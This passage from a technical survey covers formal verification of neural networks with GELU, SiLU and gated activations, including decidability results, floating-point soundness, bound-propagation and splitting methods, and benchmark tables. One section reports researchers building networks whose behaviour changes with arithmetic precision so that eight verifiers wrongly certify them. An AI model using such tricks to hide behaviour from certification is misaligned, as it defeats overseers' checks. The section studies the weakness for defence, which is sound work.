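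GELU is harder to classify because it contains the error function, an integral of e^(−t²) that can't be written using only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. The substitution that works for sigmoid therefore doesn't work for GELU, and a positive answer to Tarski's question wouldn't obviously show that queries about GELU are decidable. Some software approximates GELU with a formula based on tanh, and the substitution does work for that version.

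Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy no algebraic relations except those that follow from e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. Tarski's question was still open in April 2026, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). In November, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) still treated Schanuel's conjecture as unproved. A proof of the conjecture would guarantee that a complete verifier for SwiGLU networks exists, but not that it is fast.

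### Queries with a margin

On a bounded set of inputs, the open problem concerns only queries whose answer could change with an arbitrarily small change to their numerical bounds, so it matters less in practice than it might seem. For example, when x is between −2 and −1, the minimum of SiLU is about −0.278465 and its slope is at most 0.1 in absolute value. If a verifier cuts this interval into 40 equal pieces and computes SiLU at the midpoint of each, every other value in a piece is within 0.00125 of the midpoint value. That is enough to prove that SiLU(x) ≥ −0.28, and 1,500 pieces are enough to prove that SiLU(x) ≥ −0.2785. The property SiLU(x) ≥ −0.278 is false, and one of the original 40 midpoints is a counterexample.

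The same procedure works for any continuous network on a bounded box of inputs, as long as the verifier can compute bounds that tighten as the pieces shrink. If the output always stays above the threshold by some margin, fine enough pieces give a proof. If the output at some input is below the threshold, so are the outputs at nearby inputs, and a fine enough grid contains one of those inputs. The search runs forever only if the lowest output exactly equals the threshold. For example, SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) − x is zero for every x, so it is never negative, but numerical bounds will generally allow slightly negative values however small the pieces are. Algebra settles this case, but recognising every such tie in a deep network is much harder, and Schanuel's conjecture would help with that.

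Sicun Gao and colleagues turned this observation into a definition, δ-decidability, in 2012. The user chooses a tolerance δ above zero, and the algorithm must report either that no counterexample exists or that one exists once the constraints are loosened by δ. The first answer is always correct, so the method is sound. The second can be a false alarm, but only for a property so close to failing that loosening the constraints by δ would break it. Allowing these false alarms makes it possible to guarantee that the algorithm always stops.

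Bournez and colleagues proved that a similar problem is NP-complete for GELU, SiLU, sigmoid and tanh, even if no layer has more than six neurons. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete. In their problem, an algorithm must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of a forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable between these limits.

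A "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is an input with a limited number of digits. The checker computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts if the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden set. The computed output is at most 1.25δ from the set in a "yes" case and more than 1.75δ from it in a "no" case, so the approximation can't cause a wrong answer. The hardness proof uses smooth neurons to approximate ReLU. For example, SiLU(100x)/100 never differs from ReLU(x) by more than 0.003, so a hard query about a ReLU network becomes an equally hard one about a smooth network. The theorem doesn't cover softmax or attention.

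A tolerance on one number is enough even for complicated properties. Isac and colleagues show how to add a few neurons to a network so that a property built from linear inequalities can be checked by the sign of a single output. For example, to require both p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, the extra neurons compute −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q), which is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise.

Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues introduced Verisig in 2018 to verify machines controlled by a sigmoid or tanh network without needing exact answers. Because the sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), Verisig rewrites each neuron as a small differential equation and joins it to the equations that govern the machine's motion. An existing solver then computes a region that encloses all possible trajectories. If this region contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe. If it does contain one, the danger may be real or the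 enclosure may be too loose. Isac and colleagues also credit Ivanov's group with a proof that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

A search that always ends can still take too long, since halving the range of each of 100 inputs produces 2^100 pieces. Tighter bounds reduce the number of pieces, as they do for ReLU networks, and most research on smooth activations is about finding such bounds.

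### Transformers and inputs of any length

Everything so far assumes a fixed number of inputs. An idealised transformer accepts sequences of any length, which is enough to make some questions undecidable. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether some input sequence makes a given transformer output 1. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message that breaks a certain rule. The paper considers encoders, which read a sequence but do not generate text. Its hardness results also apply to encoder–decoder models, which include encoders as a special case.

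Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every encoder. The result does not depend on curved functions, because their encoders use ReLU in the feed-forward layers and replace softmax with hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. The proof takes the problem of deciding whether square tiles can fill a triangular grid so that neighbouring tiles match, and translates it into an encoder. The input sequence lists the tiles, and attention uses their positions to find neighbours and check that they match. The grid can be arbitrarily large, so the sequence can be arbitrarily long, and refining bounds on a finite number of pieces cannot cover every case.

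Repetition has a similar effect on ordinary ReLU networks. Bournez and colleagues proved that when a network with four neurons per layer takes its own output as its next input, no algorithm can always determine whether it will ever reach a given region. Such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of a real number and using a few neurons to read and change one digit at a time. If the query includes a modest limit on the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete again.

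Limiting the length of the input also makes the question about transformers decidable, as does limiting the precision of the arithmetic to a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues found the following:

| Input length | Arithmetic | Is there an input that gives output 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Exact | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
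| At most n tokens, with n written as n tally marks | Any computable | Decidable; NP-complete for classes that include the encoders above |
| At most n tokens, with n written in binary | Any computable | Decidable; NEXPTIME-complete for the same classes |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, periodic position encoding | In NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, any position encoding | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |

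NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It matters how the token limit n is written, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem statement. In binary, a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 digits, so the shortest solution can be exponentially longer than the problem statement. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, which has not been proved for NP-complete problems.

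Deployed language models use fixed-width numbers and have a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If a model always computes the same output for the same prompt, one could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying every prompt. But there are too many prompts to try even at a length of ten tokens, so decidability in this sense does not make these questions answerable in practice.

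### Why a proof about real numbers can fail on a computer

Most verifiers analyse an idealised network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A layer adds up thousands of terms, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and can even vary from run to run. Smooth activations add another source of differences, because computers approximate exponentials and the error function, and not all libraries use the same approximation.

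Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that these discrepancies can invalidate a verifier's conclusions. They used numerical error to refute claims that a network was robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Their own results apply more broadly. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the idealised network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce.

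A careful implementation of interval arithmetic rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the final interval always contains the exact sum. If the deployed network adds the same numbers in the same order and with the same precision, the interval contains its result too. Szász and colleagues proved that the interval can miss the network's result if the order is different. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding them doesn't solve the problem. Methods that propagate formulas instead of intervals have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very similar. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, since its proof would still be about the idealised network.

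Szász and colleagues then tested eight well-known verifiers on a small ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits. They modified the network so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers certified as robust at least some modified networks that could fail in another environment, so none was practically sound.

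Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. The result matters most to someone who receives a model from an untrusted developer and relies on a certificate to rule out hidden behaviour. That person would need to know the model's weights and also where and how it will run.

### Verifying the network that runs

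A wide enough margin protects against both rounding and ties. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the total rounding error in a sum of n numbers to (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single addition. The limit holds for any order of addition, provided each addition rounds to the nearest floating-point number and nothing overflows. A verifier could widen its bounds by this amount at every layer and carry the extra uncertainty forward.

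The limit on rounding error depends heavily on precision. For 4,096 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it is about 0.024 in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, it is about 1,600, which is too large to be useful. Hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit precision, so a verifier must account for the format each operation uses.

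Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. If the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounding rules is practically sound. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step and makes rounding errors easier to bound. But it doesn't make verification easy. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks, which use such low-precision numbers, is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger.

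Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a benchmark that includes 57 properties of individual activation functions, among them GELU and a gated linear unit. A property might state that the function always increases or that it stays within certain linear bounds. Tools have to prove the 44 properties that hold and refute the other 13. Simple calculus would settle these questions for the ideal functions, but in floating-point arithmetic each one needs its own proof.

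*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a wider gap between the verified network and the running one. Developers usually export a model to another file format before verification, and the conversion can change details such as how the model treats padding or which tokens attention ignores. A correct certificate for the exported version may then not apply to the model that runs. TorchLean avoids this by defining the model once, inside Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The definition becomes a graph of basic operations, which TorchLean can evaluate with real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, intervals or linear bounds. An outside verifier can still search for a proof, but TorchLean checks the resulting certificate against the graph instead of trusting the verifier.

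TorchLean also covers operations that large models use, including softmax attention with its masks. But its fast GPU operations call outside code, which George and colleagues explicitly leave outside the verification. For example, FlashAttention computes softmax attention in blocks to save memory, and TorchLean relates it to the usual formula through theorems about the mathematical specification. A GPU program that adds up the blocks in a different order can still round differently, and those theorems don't bound the difference.

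## Bounding and splitting GELU and other curved activations

A verifier can handle a GELU neuron much as it handles an unstable ReLU, by enclosing the curve between two straight lines and splitting the neuron's input range if the resulting bound is too loose. But because GELU is curved, some error remains after every split.

### Enclosing a curve between two lines

GELU's second derivative is (2 − z²)·e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). It is positive between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41), so the curve bends upwards there and downwards everywhere else. Where a curve bends upwards, a secant (the line through two points of the curve) lies above the curve between those points, and a tangent lies below it.

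Suppose a neuron's input lies between −0.5 and 0.5. GELU is −0.154 at one end and 0.346 at the other, so the secant is 0.5z + 0.096. The tangent at zero is 0.5z. Therefore

0.5z ≤ GELU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.096

on the whole interval. The secant is furthest from the curve at z = 0, where the gap is 0.096. In general the gap is at most M·w²/8, where w is the width of the interval and M is the largest size of the second derivative on it. GELU's second derivative peaks at about 0.80, at zero, so the formula gives about 0.10 for this interval and 0.025 for either half of it.

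ReLU starts with a larger gap than GELU on the same interval, because the upper edge of its triangle passes 0.25 above the corner at zero, but one split at zero closes that gap. For GELU, each round of halving only divides the upper bound on the gap by four. Nine rounds, which produce 512 pieces, bring the bound below a millionth, but no number of rounds brings it to zero.

Wider intervals can include points where the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for these cases. If the interval contains zero, the secant through its ends is still a valid upper bound for GELU. The lower bound is a tangent whose point of contact can vary within limits found by binary search. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the direction of bending changes at most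 once, and the verifier treats the curve like an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid.

A verifier could also bound each side of the curve with several line segments, but *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) describes one upper and one lower line as the most efficient and most widely adopted choice. With two lines per neuron, a verifier can carry the bounds through the network by simple substitution.

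### Carrying the lines through a network

Bound propagation usually runs backwards. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear formula is easy to minimize over a box, because each input takes whichever end of its range makes the formula smaller.

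The verifier needs the range of each neuron's input before it can draw the lines. It finds this range by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, the method can handle any operation for which a computer can efficiently find enclosing lines.

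The two-neuron network that showed how ReLU splitting works can also show what changes with GELU:

f(x₁, x₂) = GELU(x₁ + x₂) − GELU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Its true minimum is again 0, which it reaches wherever x₂ = 0, and the property to prove is again f > −0.1. Let s = x₁ + x₂ be the sum neuron's input, which lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and let d = x₁ − x₂ be the difference neuron's input, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The difference neuron has a negative weight, so the verifier uses its upper line, the secant 0.777d + 0.234. For the sum neuron it can use the tangent at s = 0.5, which is 0.867s − 0.088. Substituting both gives

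f ≥ 0.090x₁ + 1.64x₂ − 0.322,

which is smallest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, where it equals −0.277. No other choice of lines gives a better bound, so the verifier has to split.

For GELU, splitting at d = 0.5 works. Splitting at d = 0, the only sensible choice with ReLU, fails because the best bound for the part with d above zero is −0.125. In the lower part of the new split, the secant is 0.5d + 0.096, and the bound rises to 0. In the upper part, the secant is 1.054d − 0.181. Keeping the old tangent for the sum neuron would give a bound of only −0.187, but the tangent at about s = 0.90 has the same slope as the secant and gives f ≥ 2.11x₂ − 0.033. The output is therefore at least −0.033 everywhere, which proves the property.

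A single split of the ReLU version showed that its minimum was exactly 0. For the GELU version, more splits bring the bound closer to 0 but can't prove f ≥ 0, because the minimum is also exactly 0.

Changing the tangent, as in the upper part, is another common technique. The lines that fit one neuron most closely don't always give the best bound on the output. α-CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, therefore adjusts the lines' slopes or points of contact for all neurons together by gradient descent. Every setting it tries gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time.

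### GenBaB

A verifier for curved activations must choose which neuron to split and where to split it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers still typically apply case splitting to piecewise-linear neurons. Shi and colleagues' GenBaB extends case splitting to almost any operation. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN's adjustable lines with branch and bound.

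GenBaB first runs bound propagation without splitting. If that doesn't settle the query, it starts a branch-and-bound search. For each split, it selects a neuron with range [l, u] and a point p inside that range, then creates two subproblems with the ranges [l, p] and [p, u].

GenBaB does two things to make each step fast enough to repeat many times. It processes many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, and after splitting a neuron, it updates only that neuron's range. The ranges of later neurons stay unchanged, so they are still sound but looser than if they were recomputed.

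GenBaB chooses the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split. The best p depends only on the activation function, l and u, so GenBaB can find it in advance. For a function of one variable, it considers every pair of l and u between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, about half a million pairs, and stores the best p for each in a lookup table. The table is 4 megabytes, and building it for GELU took 82 seconds. During verification, GenBaB uses the entry for the nearest pair, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. For the sine function between −2 and 3, for example, the best p is 1.52, far from the midpoint of 0.5.

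The table does not depend on the query. In the two-neuron example, splitting at d = 0.5 worked well because the original bound was lowest at a point where d was 0.5, and the new secants are exact there. A rule based on area alone would select such a point only by coincidence.

Choosing the neuron is harder. Ideally, the verifier would compute the new output bound for every possible split, but that would take far too long, so GenBaB estimates these bounds. During the initial pass, it saves a pair of linear formulas that bound each neuron's input in terms of the network's inputs. To score a split, it recomputes the lines only for the operations that the neuron feeds into, then substitutes the saved formulas instead of working back through the earlier layers. Shi and colleagues call this "bound propagation with shortcuts". The rule that Bunel and colleagues designed for ReLU networks gives cruder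 estimates because it goes back only one step and drops the remaining linear terms.

### How much splitting helps

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They checked whether a network's classification stays the same when every pixel value can change by up to ε = 1/255 of the full scale. They trained the networks to resist such changes, because otherwise proofs would be possible only for much smaller changes. They removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. They kept up to 100 of the remaining images per network, with a time limit of 300 seconds each. The results below are therefore counts of hard cases, not percentages of all images. A "4×100" network has four layers of 100 neurons.

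| Network | No splitting | Midpoint splits, older neuron rule | Midpoint splits, shortcut rule | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |

Splitting helps with GELU, even though it never makes a neuron exactly linear. But the benefit shrinks as the networks get wider, from 38 additional proofs to 32 and then 12. On the widest GELU network, full GenBaB, which chooses neurons and splitting points more carefully, did no better than the simplest form of splitting. The careful choice mattered most for sine, which bends back and forth repeatedly.

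Splitting also helps less with larger perturbations. On 4×100 GELU networks, it raised the number of proofs from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. Wider input ranges loosen the bounding lines throughout the network, and a few hundred seconds of splitting may not be enough to compensate. On a larger GELU network with convolutions and residual connections, however, splitting raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74.

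Splitting produced more proofs for six of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits and made no difference for the other two. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on those two were too loose, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. In the same comparison, an attack on one of the networks found counterexamples for all but 92 images. An earlier verifier's developers had reported 96 proofs for that network, so some of those proofs must have been wrong.

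GenBaB also handles operations with more than one input, such as products. On two recurrent networks that contain products, it increased the number of proofs from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 out of 100. On three small attention networks, the number rose from 444 to 450, from 388 to 455 and from 176 to 232 out of 500. Another 23 queries concerned networks that plan the operation of power grids, and involved sines, sigmoids, products and squares. GenBaB proved 22 of them, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack refuted the remaining one. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) similarly uses quick bounds during training and GenBaB's splitting for the final certificates.

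### Why the transformer results say little about GELU

GenBaB's largest improvements were on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. On the smallest, splitting raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49 out of a possible 67. But the feed-forward layers in these transformers use ReLU. Shi and colleagues also ran a version that split only the ReLUs and used fixed enclosures for everything else:

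| Transformer | No splitting | Only ReLUs split | Full GenBaB | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting the other operations added only one or two proofs per model, so these figures mostly confirm that ReLU splitting works, even inside a transformer. The experiments didn't include a transformer with GELU in its feed-forward layers, which would have no ReLUs to split. The feed-forward results suggest that splitting would still help there, but they don't show how much.

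Competition results leave the same question open. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, with GenBaB included, took first place among 13 tools. But its overview of the test networks lists ReLU for most of them and doesn't mention GELU or SiLU. The runner-up, Vibecheck, adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines only for ReLU. The competition does include two vision transformers from GenBaB's developers, each with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of images correctly and replace layer normalization with batch normalization, which is affine once training ends.

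### Tighter lines for any activation

Adjustable bounding lines used to require separate mathematics for each activation function. SLiR, the method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), replaces most of that work with one rule. For any slope m, the line m·z + b is a valid upper bound on f over [l, u] if b is the largest value of f(z) − m·z on that interval. If b is the smallest value, the line is a valid lower bound.

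On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives b = 0.096 for GELU, the same secant as before. A slope of 0.6 gives b = 0.146. This line is also valid, but it is never better than the secant because it meets the secant at the left end and lies above it everywhere else. SLiR avoids such slopes by computing the convex hull of the curve (the smallest convex shape that contains it) and using only slopes that occur on the hull's edge.

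For sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives b exactly. GELU and SiLU have no such formula, and a separate search for b at every step of gradient descent would be too slow. SLiR therefore encloses the function once between two piecewise-linear functions and finds b from those. It uses a limit on the activation function's slope to make sure the enclosure is valid between the points it samples. For example, a function whose slope never exceeds 1.2 can't rise by more than 0.012 over a distance of 0.01.

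Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on convolutional networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using 100 images for each. Neither method split any neurons. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Network | α-CROWN | SLiR | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU, digits | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 21 | 60 |
| SiLU, digits | 47 | 76 | 86 |
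| SiLU, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 23 | 61 |

The difference is larger for SiLU, probably because α-CROWN has lines designed for GELU but builds its SiLU lines from simpler operations, which loosens the bounds. On the digit networks, SLiR took about 1.5 times as long as α-CROWN.

Adjusting the lines contributed little to SLiR's advantage on these two functions. On the SiLU network for digits, SLiR proved 76 cases before any adjustment, and two older methods that choose one good pair of lines and keep it also proved 76. For GELU, adjustment added three proofs on digits and one on CIFAR-10. Bounds that use two lines per neuron may be close to their limit on these networks. If so, further progress would have to come from splitting or a different kind of enclosure. Kern and colleagues didn't compare SLiR with GenBaB's splitting, but the two could be combined, since GenBaB accepts any valid pair of lines.

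### Replacing the curve with straight pieces

A verifier can instead replace each curved activation with a piecewise-linear function and track the error. For example, 60 secants, each 0.1 wide, cover GELU from −3 to 3 and stay within 0.001 of the curve, by the formula M·w²/8. In the two-neuron network, replacing both GELUs changes the output by at most 0.002. A complete ReLU verifier can establish that the new network's minimum is exactly 0, so the original satisfies f ≥ −0.002. The answer is exact for the replacement and sound for the original, and it leaves the query open only if the original's margin is smaller than the error.

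This precision can make the replacement network dozens of times larger than the original, because a continuous function with 60 linear pieces takes 59 ReLUs to write, one for each corner. Errors in early layers also pass through the later weights, which can magnify them.

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by placing pieces where they reduce error most. GELU's second derivative near z = 2.5 is less than a tenth of its peak, so pieces there can be three times as wide as those near the peak for the same error. For each neuron, the method computes the smallest error it can achieve with two pieces, three pieces and so on. It then bounds the error in the network's output by a weighted sum of the neurons' errors. Dividing a fixed number of pieces among the neurons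 becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space. A mixed-integer solver then bounds the output of the replacement network, with the errors included as extra variables.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions during training, with between 20 and 22,000 parameters. The output bounds were consistently narrower than when every neuron received the same number of pieces, and the total time was similar. They suggest that their way of placing breakpoints could also help GenBaB choose splitting points. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses curved pieces instead. It approximates activations with piecewise polynomials and bounds the error over the whole real line. Computing these polynomials is slow but only has to be done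 once for each activation function. Schwartz and colleagues' knapsack calculation depends on the network's weights, so it has to be repeated for every new network. For small networks it can take a significant share of the total time, although many queries about the same network can reuse the result.

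## Gated layers: SwiGLU, products and bilinear layers

Replacing a curved activation with straight pieces makes an ordinary layer piecewise linear. A gated layer stays nonlinear, because it multiplies two readings of the same input. ReGLU isolates the problem, since its gate already consists of straight pieces. Take the two readings from the earlier examples and let one gate the other:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) · (x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

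The gate is on throughout this box, so a ReLU verifier would have nothing left to split. But f is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², which curves upwards along x₁ and downwards along x₂, so a linear program can't minimise it exactly. ReGLU is therefore piecewise quadratic. A neuron in a second ReGLU layer switches where a quadratic function of the input crosses zero. That boundary is generally curved, so the regions are no longer polytopes.

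### Bounding a product

Let g be the gate's output, between g_L and g_U, and let v be the ungated value, between v_L and v_U. The product (g − g_L)(v − v_L) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on gv. The other three combinations of endpoints give the rest:

- gv ≥ g_L·v + v_L·g − g_L·v_L
- gv ≥ g_U·v + v_U·g − g_U·v_U
- gv ≤ g_U·v + v_L·g − g_U·v_L
- gv ≤ g_L·v + v_U·g − g_L·v_U

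These four planes form the McCormick envelope, which G. P. McCormick published in 1976 for general optimization problems. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026), which applies it to pricing, describes it as the tightest convex relaxation of a product over a box.

For a gate g in [0, 2] and a value v in [−1, 1], the lower planes are −g and 2v + g − 2, and the upper planes are g and 2v − g + 2. At the centre of the box, where g = 1 and v = 0, the product is 0, but the planes only bound it between −1 and 1. The gap between the product and the lower bound is the smaller of (g − g_L)(v − v_L) and (g_U − g)(v_U − v). This gap is largest at the centre, where it equals the product of the two interval widths divided by 4, or 2 × 2/4 = 1 here. The largest gap between the product and the upper bound is the same.

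Halving the interval of one factor halves the worst gap between the product and its envelope. Halving both intervals divides the gap by four but takes four pieces, whereas a curve like GELU needs only two pieces for the same reduction. *Hierarchical Contact-Rich Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Manipulation using Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025), a paper on robot planning, gives each piece its own envelope and uses binary variables to choose among the pieces. One binary variable makes the encoding of a ReLU exact, but the encoding of a product remains approximate because the variable only selects a smaller envelope.

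In the two-input example, suppose we want to prove that f < 2.5. The true maximum is 2.25, at x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0. The gate ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and the value from −0.5 to 1.5, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. No input reaches that bound, because the gate is 2.5 only at (1.5, 1), where the value is 0.5. Writing the McCormick planes in terms of x₁ and x₂ preserves part of this dependence between the gate and the value, and lowers the bound to 2.75. Splitting the gate's range at 1.5 then gives a bound of 2.25 on each side, which proves the property.

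Bounding SwiGLU introduces two errors, one from the SiLU curve and one from the product. If the gate's input lies in [−1, 1], SiLU's output lies between −0.269 and 0.731. With a value in [−2, 2], the error from the product can reach 1. The secant above SiLU is off by at most 0.23 on the gate's interval, and multiplying by a value of up to 2 raises that to 0.46. DeepSeek-V4 clamps the gate and the value to about 10, but without tighter bounds, the error for one neuron could still be as large as 51.

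### Verifiers on gated and polynomial networks

Nobody appears to have published a proof about a complete network with SwiGLU layers. The closest work is *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which computes sound bounds for parts of open-weight language models, including a feed-forward layer with 8,192 SwiGLU neurons from Llama 3.2 1B. To choose the input set, the researchers ran paraphrases of a sentence through the model, recorded the vector for one token at a given layer, and took the smallest box that contained all the recorded vectors. Verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sample and block. By contrast, the synthetic transformer in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which has two layers and 1,218 parameters, uses an ordinary ReLU feed-forward layer.

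Formulas for bounding products already exist, so accumulated error is a more likely reason for this scarcity. auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation, derives bounds automatically for general computational graphs, and Shi and colleagues have split products in small recurrent and attention networks. But if the bound on each of 8,192 products were loose by 0.01 and each product had an output weight of 0.02, the errors could add up to about 1.6 in a single output of one layer.

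Networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication give a better idea of how hard products are to verify. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers without activation functions. Each layer computes a new linear function of the image, multiplies it entry by entry with the layer's input, and adds the result to that input. The output is therefore a polynomial whose degree rises by one with each layer.

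Their verifier bounds the whole polynomial at once. To find a lower bound on a function h, it adds α·(xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ) for every input xᵢ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of that input's range. The added terms are never positive within these ranges, so the sum never exceeds h. If α is large enough, the sum is also convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum. In the two-input example, with h = x₂² − x₁² and α = 1, the sum has a minimum of −2.375, so f is at most 2.375. This proves f < 2.5 without a split. When the verifier has to split, it halves the widest input range.

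The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and for which the verifier proved that no change of up to ε per pixel alters the classification. DeepT-Fast is an earlier method that tracks some of the dependence between quantities. STL10 contains 96 × 96 pixel colour photographs.

| Images | Degree | ε | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | Convex bounds with splitting | Most possible |
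|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| STL10 | 4 | 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Interval bounds proved no cases for any network in this comparison. Convex bounds came close to the maximum for degree 2, but on CIFAR-10 they left a much larger gap for degree 4. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't scale to high degrees.

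For degree 2, they also wrote the query as one explicit quadratic formula and gave it to the commercial solver Gurobi. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, with networks of 16 hidden units, both methods settled all 460 correctly classified images and agreed on the totals. Gurobi averaged 250 seconds and the new verifier 1 second. At larger ε, though, Gurobi finished some cases on which the new verifier ran out of time. On STL10, Gurobi ran out of memory. Those images have 27,648 input values, so the formula needs a table of about 760 million coefficients.

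### Keeping the product and dropping the activation

The product is the convenient part of a gated layer for interpretability. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed removing the activation function and keeping the product, which leaves a bilinear layer, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where W and V are weight matrices.

Neuron a in this layer multiplies the readings w_a·x and v_a·x, where w_a and v_a are row a of W and V. Multiplying out the two sums gives

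(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ B_aij xᵢxⱼ, with B_aij = w_ai v_aj.

The numbers B_aij form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table with one index for the neuron and two for the inputs. The tensor describes the layer completely, and the description holds for every input because the layer has no on/off states.

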